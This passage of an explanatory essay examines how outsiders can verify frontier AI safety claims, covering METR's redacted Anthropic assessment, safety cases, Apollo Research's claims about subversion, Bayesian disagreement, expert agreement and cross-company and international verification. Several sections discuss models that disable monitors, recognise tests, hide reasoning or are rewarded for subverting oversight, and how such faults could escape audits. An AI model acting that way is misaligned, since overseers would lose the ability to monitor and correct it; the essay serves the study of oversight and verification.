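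The Forum's conditions don't fully resolve the matter, because they let companies protect critical interests in intellectual property. Anthropic could reasonably say that its most informative research data qualifies, and a report could then omit most of the evidence while meeting every other standard. The conditions also leave open who decides whether an interest is critical, and Anthropic alone decided this for METR's assessment.

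METR took no money from Anthropic, but it still depends on companies for access, which no law yet requires them to give. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A company that dislikes one evaluator's reports could invite a more lenient one next time and still comply with the accord, which calls for an independent auditor but does not appear to say who should choose it.

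Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, and received and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such conflicts will be common as long as AI companies most want to hire the people best able to judge them.

METR shows little sign of having softened its conclusions. It contradicted Anthropic on the early-warning threshold, criticised the wording of the public estimate and revealed that the company had dropped a planned check. Readers can see only the disagreements that were made public, but an evaluator mainly concerned with staying on good terms with Anthropic would probably have kept quiet about at least one of these.

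Somebody other than METR could also read the removed evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any assessment, but he wants Congress to see the full version and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then hear from METR and Anthropic's researchers in private and ask their own experts whether the evidence supports the estimate. They would have to protect the material from leaks, and they might disagree about it, as METR's own team did.

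## How can records lead people to agree that a system is sound?

METR's evaluators at Anthropic all had access to the same evidence but were still unsure how to combine it. People who want to agree about a system need access to its records and a shared account of what those records are meant to prove. In several dangerous industries, engineers write this account as a safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

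*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument about the use of a system in a particular setting, which its authors must be able to defend. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The writer starts with a main claim, for example that a company can let a model edit its code for three months without the model disabling the monitoring system. The writer then divides this into smaller claims that somebody can check. These might be that the model never tried to disable the monitor in tests, that the monitor covers every machine the model can use, and that staff can stop the model within a minute. The writer must give evidence for each smaller claim and explain why the smaller claims together establish the main claim.

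The argument linking the evidence to the main claim often needs the most scrutiny. The test report could be accurate and the claim still false, because the model behaved well only when it recognised a test. Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater, and a good safety case lists the known defeaters with an answer to each. Some defeaters undermine the evidence, such as a finding that the tests used an older version of the model. Others directly contradict the claim, such as a log showing that the model switched off the monitor. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that AI regulation can't work well unless developers state the assumptions behind their evaluations, since critics can easily overlook unwritten assumptions.

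The structure of the argument also affects how much confidence the same evidence justifies. Suppose a case rests on four claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true. If the system is safe only when all four are true, the chance that it is safe is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. If any one of them is enough to prevent harm, harm can occur only when all four are false, and the chance of that is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Both figures assume that the claims fail independently. A model that recognises tests and hides its reasoning could make several of them false at once, so the second figure would be far too low.

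Writing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". When the people writing a safety case already believe its conclusion, someone else needs to read it and try to prove them wrong.

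*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI companies set up processes for producing and reviewing safety cases, and that governments encourage companies to share them. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its September 2026 guidelines for frontier training cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and investigations of incidents of model misbehavior. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that it requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

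Some of the evidence for such a case is easy to check. OpenAI says it can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and an outsider could confirm that by timing it. It is harder to establish that someone would notice a problem and give the order in time. The company also writes the case and decides whether it is good enough, so a sceptic has little reason to accept its decision unless somebody else has examined the evidence.

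### One claim from start to finish

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 2026) sets out the four claims that Apollo later agreed to assess at OpenAI. Development records matter most for the first claim, that training gave the model no incentive for subversion. Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model's attempt to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Switching off a monitor or planting a hidden goal in the next model's training data would count.

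Developers might never intend to reward subversion and still do so. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a task usually becomes more likely if it scores better than the model's other attempts at the same task, whatever the reason. An auditor could therefore calculate, for each task:

incentive = average score of attempts with subversion − average score of attempts without it

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to speed up a program. In four of them it switches off a monitor that was slowing the program down. Those four attempts score 0.9 on average, while the other 96 average 0.5. The incentive to switch off the monitor is the difference, 0.4, even though the grader measures only speed.

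The company then adds a check that catches four-fifths of these attempts and scores them zero. The rest still score 0.9, so the average score for subversion falls to 0.18 and the incentive to −0.32. Training now discourages subversion on average, but an auditor who saw only the average would miss that it still rewards the attempts that escape the check, and that the model might learn to make only those.

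Apollo's proposal for assessing training runs lists the main records an auditor would want. The table suggests how each one could count for or against the claim that a system is sound.

| Record | Would support the claim | Would refute it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders and reward signals | In every version, tampering with oversight scored no better than honest work | One version gave tampering higher scores | Nobody may have recognised subtler tampering |
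| Reinforcement-learning tasks | The model could pass every task within the rules | On some tasks, only attempts that disabled a safeguard could pass | The model may extend a habit of harmless shortcuts to its monitors |
| The model's attempts | A large random sample contains no rewarded subversion | Rewarded cases turn up, and become more common during training | Rare cases may lie outside the sample |
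| Fine-tuning data | Examples show a model accepting correction | Examples present hiding something from staff as good behaviour | Data from a model with a hidden trait can look harmless |
| Checkpoints | Tests find no change that rewarded subversion would explain | Subversion increases after training on tasks that rewarded it | Later checkpoints may hide the behaviour better |
| Responses to warning signs | Staff traced each sign to its cause and removed the cause | Staff knew a reward encouraged subversion and kept it | Staff may not have written down every warning |

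The sample of attempts needs to be very large. Suppose a run contains 50 million attempts and an auditor finds no rewarded subversion in a random 100,000. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, which still allows as many as 1,500 cases in the whole run. It is unclear how many cases it takes to teach a model such a habit. The auditor would do better to look mainly at tasks where the model had access to a monitor, a log or its own grader.

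The claim that training never rewarded subversion is much easier to refute than to prove. A single grader that gave higher scores for tampering would refute it, even if that grader was in use for only a day. The developer might then make a weaker claim, that training briefly rewarded subversion and later stages removed the habit. This could be true, but it needs different evidence, including tests of checkpoints from before and after those later stages.

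Even if the original claim is true, the model may still be unsafe, because models sometimes pick up traits nobody rewarded, as the experiments with insecure code and harmless-looking numbers showed. Apollo therefore also wants evidence from strong tests, the model's use inside the company and the model's reasoning.

Open models let outsiders test part of the claim themselves. Apollo and OpenAI had found that o3 increasingly sided with graders as its reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Ai2's Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model favour its grader, but only weak evidence about o3, which had different tasks and rewards. Vigji published the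 code, the invented training documents and every test output, so anyone who doubts the result can check for mistakes.

### When shared evidence brings people together

Suppose an auditor works through every record in the table and finds nothing wrong. Whether this convinces anybody depends on what they believed before and on how they think an unsound system's records would have looked. Bayes' rule combines the two:

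new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the system is sound ÷ chance of it if the system is unsound)

Suppose an optimist puts the odds that a system is sound at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, and a sceptic puts them at 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. Both see the same clean record and think it is 20 times more likely if the system is sound than if it is not. The optimist moves to 180 to 1, which is more than 99 per cent, and the sceptic to 5 to 1, about 83 per cent. The gap between their estimates shrinks from 70 percentage points to about 16.

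The optimist and the sceptic might still disagree about releasing the system. If they have agreed to approve only systems with at least a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the optimist will vote yes and the sceptic no. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the sceptic's estimate to 99 per cent. A second audit of the same log would raise it by less, because both auditors would miss anything that the log left out.

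But suppose the sceptic thinks an unsound system would have left the same record. The sceptic's ratio is then 1, so the sceptic stays at 20 per cent while the optimist rises to 99. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but the evidence has pushed them further apart because they disagree about what the record means.

The sceptic has a serious argument, because a model capable of deception may also recognise when it is being tested, as Apollo Research (2026) warned in May. Such a model might leave clean test results and monitoring logs, and reasoning that looks harmless.

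Few people would think that every unsound system can hide its faults completely. Suppose that some can, that the other unsound systems leave a clean record one time in 20, and that sound systems always leave one. The table shows what each person ends up believing, depending on how many unsound systems they think can hide their faults.

| Share of unsound systems that can hide completely | Evidence favours soundness by | Optimist ends at | Sceptic ends at |
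|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 1 | 99% | 83% |
| 10% | 6.9 to 1 | 98% | 63% |
| 25% | 3.5 to 1 | 97% | 47% |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 94% | 32% |
| All | 1 to 1 | 90% | 20% |

The first column matters little to the optimist, who is at least 90 per cent confident in every row, but the sceptic's conclusion depends almost entirely on it. An optimist who wants to persuade the sceptic should therefore spend less time collecting clean records and more time showing that a bad system's records would have revealed its problems.

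More evidence of the same kind may not lead people to agree. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that people who are even slightly uncertain about how to interpret evidence can still disagree substantially, no matter how much evidence they share.

Researchers could test how often unsound models leave clean records by building 60 of them, hiding the faults as well as they can, and giving the records to auditors who don't know which models are unsound. If the auditors found something wrong in all 60, the rule of three would put the rate of clean records from such models below about 5 per cent. If sound models always left clean records, a sound model would then be at least 20 times as likely to leave one as an unsound model like these. A sceptic could still object that planted faults are easier to find than faults that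 develop on their own. That objection is fair, but it is much narrower than the original disagreement, and researchers can work on it by planting more realistic faults.

Evidence against a system may produce agreement more easily than evidence for it. If the auditor finds evidence that is ten times more likely to appear when a system is unsound, the optimist's confidence that the system is sound drops to about 47 per cent and the sceptic's to about 2 per cent. They are still far apart, but neither would approve the system if approval required 95 per cent confidence.

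### Publish the evidence, test a claim or trust an expert

In September 2026, AI companies and evaluators were discussing how outsiders could verify safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that this was premature. Most companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove, and no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

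Cotra thinks far more concrete evidence is needed first. Investigators should form hypotheses about the risks, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, an approach Cotra calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

Publication would help rival companies too. According to Cotra, sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, so researchers learn about one another's methods mainly from public papers and reports, which often lack the detail they need. Publication also brings in scientists outside the industry. A catastrophe would hurt them as much as anyone, but they gain less than company employees from faster development, so they might want different safety standards. If evaluators have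 to show their evidence and methods, outsiders can see which of them do good work, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

Cotra accepts that disclosure will never be complete. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion had an appendix on its methods but did not include the prompts that the investigators gave the AI models reading the transcripts. Cotra still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is about as good as Cotra's own.

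Apollo Research prefers to start from specific claims and try to verify or falsify them. If the developer and evaluators agree beforehand that one rewarded case of subversion would refute the first claim, the developer can't easily dismiss the case afterwards as unimportant. The result also bears directly on whether the developer should continue, because Apollo thinks it can't safely do so unless it can confidently make all four claims. Six people with four months at OpenAI can't investigate everything, and a short list of claims gives them a reason to ask for particular records.

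The risk is that the list of claims leaves out one that turns out to be false. A system could pass on all four of Apollo's claims and still be dangerous because its weights are easy to steal. Apollo limits its claims to scheming and presents its principles as a minimal starting point. The method also fits much of what Cotra wants, since evaluators can publish the evidence for and against each claim.

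A third approach is to let trusted experts see everything and report their conclusions, as accountants do when they audit a company's books. The best argument for it is that some evidence, such as working attack methods and users' private conversations, should never become public. An expert who has read all the records may well understand a system better than many scientists who have read only the public ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that independent evaluators often have legitimacy because they have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. It also acknowledges that evaluations can't show with confidence that a particular system is safe.

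Companies can support experts' independence with rules, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, for cooling-off periods and for settling disputes. Even so, anyone who relies on an expert's verdict has to estimate how often that expert would approve an unsound system. If a sceptic thinks it would happen half the time, an approval should no more than double the sceptic's odds that the system is sound, for example from 1 to 4 (20 per cent) to 1 to 2 (33 per cent). Accountants and aircraft inspectors have decades of past judgements that others can check, but AI evaluators have only a few years' worth, and nobody yet knows how many of their reassuring conclusions were right.

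Relying on an expert's verdict makes most sense for narrow factual questions. To establish whether a grader saw the model's reasoning between steps 2,000 and 3,000, an expert needs only access, competence and honesty. There is no settled scientific method for deciding whether a clean record means that a model isn't scheming, so Cotra's approach seems better suited to that question. A sceptic who can read the evidence may discover that a hidden fault would probably have shown up, whereas "we found the risk to be low" gives the sceptic no evidence to assess. Many readers of METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic were in roughly that position.

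### How often experts agree

Trusting a panel of experts would be easier if experts who read the same material usually reached the same conclusion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often experienced AI safety researchers agree on which of two research proposals is better.

The team started with 93 proposals written by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have led to them. After adding some questions of their own, they used the model to write new proposals. For each question, four researchers read three proposals and scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

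Before the discussion, the estimated rate of agreement was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. Afterwards, it was 68 per cent among the judgements in which researchers had strong confidence. Researchers were compared with the two in the other pair, so the increase doesn't just reflect people deferring to the colleague they had talked to. But the figures don't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of leaving out less confident judgements.

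Some researchers disagreed because one of them had misread a proposal. Discussion should clear up most of these cases. Others disagreed about how well a technique would work, which is closer to the argument between the optimist and the sceptic.

For the final benchmark, the team kept only confident judgements in which the scores were at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with estimated agreement of 77 per cent. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. So another expert would disagree about one time in five, even on pairs chosen because somebody saw a clear difference.

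These results are only indirect evidence about safety cases. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Reviewers of a safety case might have weeks. They could also look up facts in the records, whereas a research proposal has no results to check yet. Both differences suggest that reviewers would agree more often than the researchers did. However, the team selected the clearest cases, and the systems people argue about most are unlikely to be so clear.

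In August 2026, AI models were worse than people at this task, so asking one to decide may not help when people disagree. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and almost all the models' results were statistically hard to tell apart from guessing. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent. If those 74 were among the 92, it matched the researchers' preference on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

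Models are useful for searching records too long for people to read, as METR's investigators found with the Hugging Face transcripts. But a sceptic would have little reason to accept a model's opinion on whether a safety case is convincing, especially if the company that wrote the case also trained the model.

### Agreement between rival companies

A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers adopt shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model.

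To help decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Companies could compare their models' perplexity if they all used the same text, split it into tokens in the same way, and had kept it out of their training data. Companies usually want their models to score well, but a company that wants to avoid extra checks would prefer its model to predict badly. Rivals would therefore need the testing record, including which version was tested and any results the company chose not to report.

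Perplexity doesn't measure whether people can follow what a model is doing, so a model that reaches the threshold could still fail the check. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass the check. That evidence would probably have to include the record of which graders could see the model's reasoning. Rivals might be willing to exchange this record early, because a developer can disclose it without revealing its data mixture or its best training methods.

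Rivals can also check some of one another's claims without trusting anyone. If a company publishes its monitoring method in enough detail, a competitor can try it on its own models. A failure would show that the method shouldn't become a shared standard yet, but it wouldn't prove that the first company lied, because the models differ.

OpenAI says it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards whether or not governments join in. Such standards could spread good methods quickly, but a company that suspects its rivals of cheating would still want somebody with the power to inspect them. A regulator could do this for companies in the same country, but no regulator has that power over both American and Chinese companies.

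### Agreement between states

Rival states have exchanged technical records before. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to broadcast the measurements from their missile flight tests without encryption, apart from limited exceptions, and to give each other the recordings. This helped each side check that the other's missiles were within the treaty's limits. Each side could also pick up the other's broadcasts and compare them with the recordings. A training run sends out no signal that outsiders could compare with its records in this way, although they can see that a large data centre exists and estimate how much power it uses.

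In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that software built into AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chips' memory. The developer would keep enough of the training record to show an inspector which run had produced each snapshot. Governments would track the chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

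Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and a forbidden run uses 10,000 of them. If every chip in that run saved at least one snapshot, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the run. The developer would then have to produce a training record that fits the snapshot and stays within the limits. For a run on 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 to have the same chance.

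States could also agree to limit the data developers train on, the models they put into use or the behaviour they reward. The table compares what inspectors would need and what they could do with methods available at the end of 2026.

| What states might agree | What inspectors would need | What works now |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of computing | A list of chips, their usage logs and saved snapshots | Inspectors can count chips and compare logs at declared sites; Shavit's snapshots are a design, and undeclared sites remain a problem |
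| No training on certain data | The data, its order and the checkpoints | Researchers have verified pretraining records for small models; hidden additions can escape cheap checks, and reinforcement learning is harder |
| Only approved models in use | A hash of each approved version, and proof that it gave a sample of answers | Prototypes work, but they don't cover undeclared machines |
| No reward for subversion | Graders, tasks, recorded attempts and staff decisions | People have to read the records and judge |

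The first three are questions of fact, which cryptography can help answer. A government could accept the answers without sharing the other side's views about AI. The fourth, like soundness itself, is a matter of judgement. Safety researchers often disagree on such matters, and the experts on each side would also suspect each other's motives.

States may therefore find it easier to agree on limits than on whether a particular system is sound. They could cap the computing power for any one training run and let each government's own experts decide what is safe below the cap. They would still have to agree on the cap, which depends partly on how dangerous they think the systems below it are. A government that thinks small runs are harmless would choose a much higher cap than one that thinks they could produce a dangerous model, even if every chip log were accurate.
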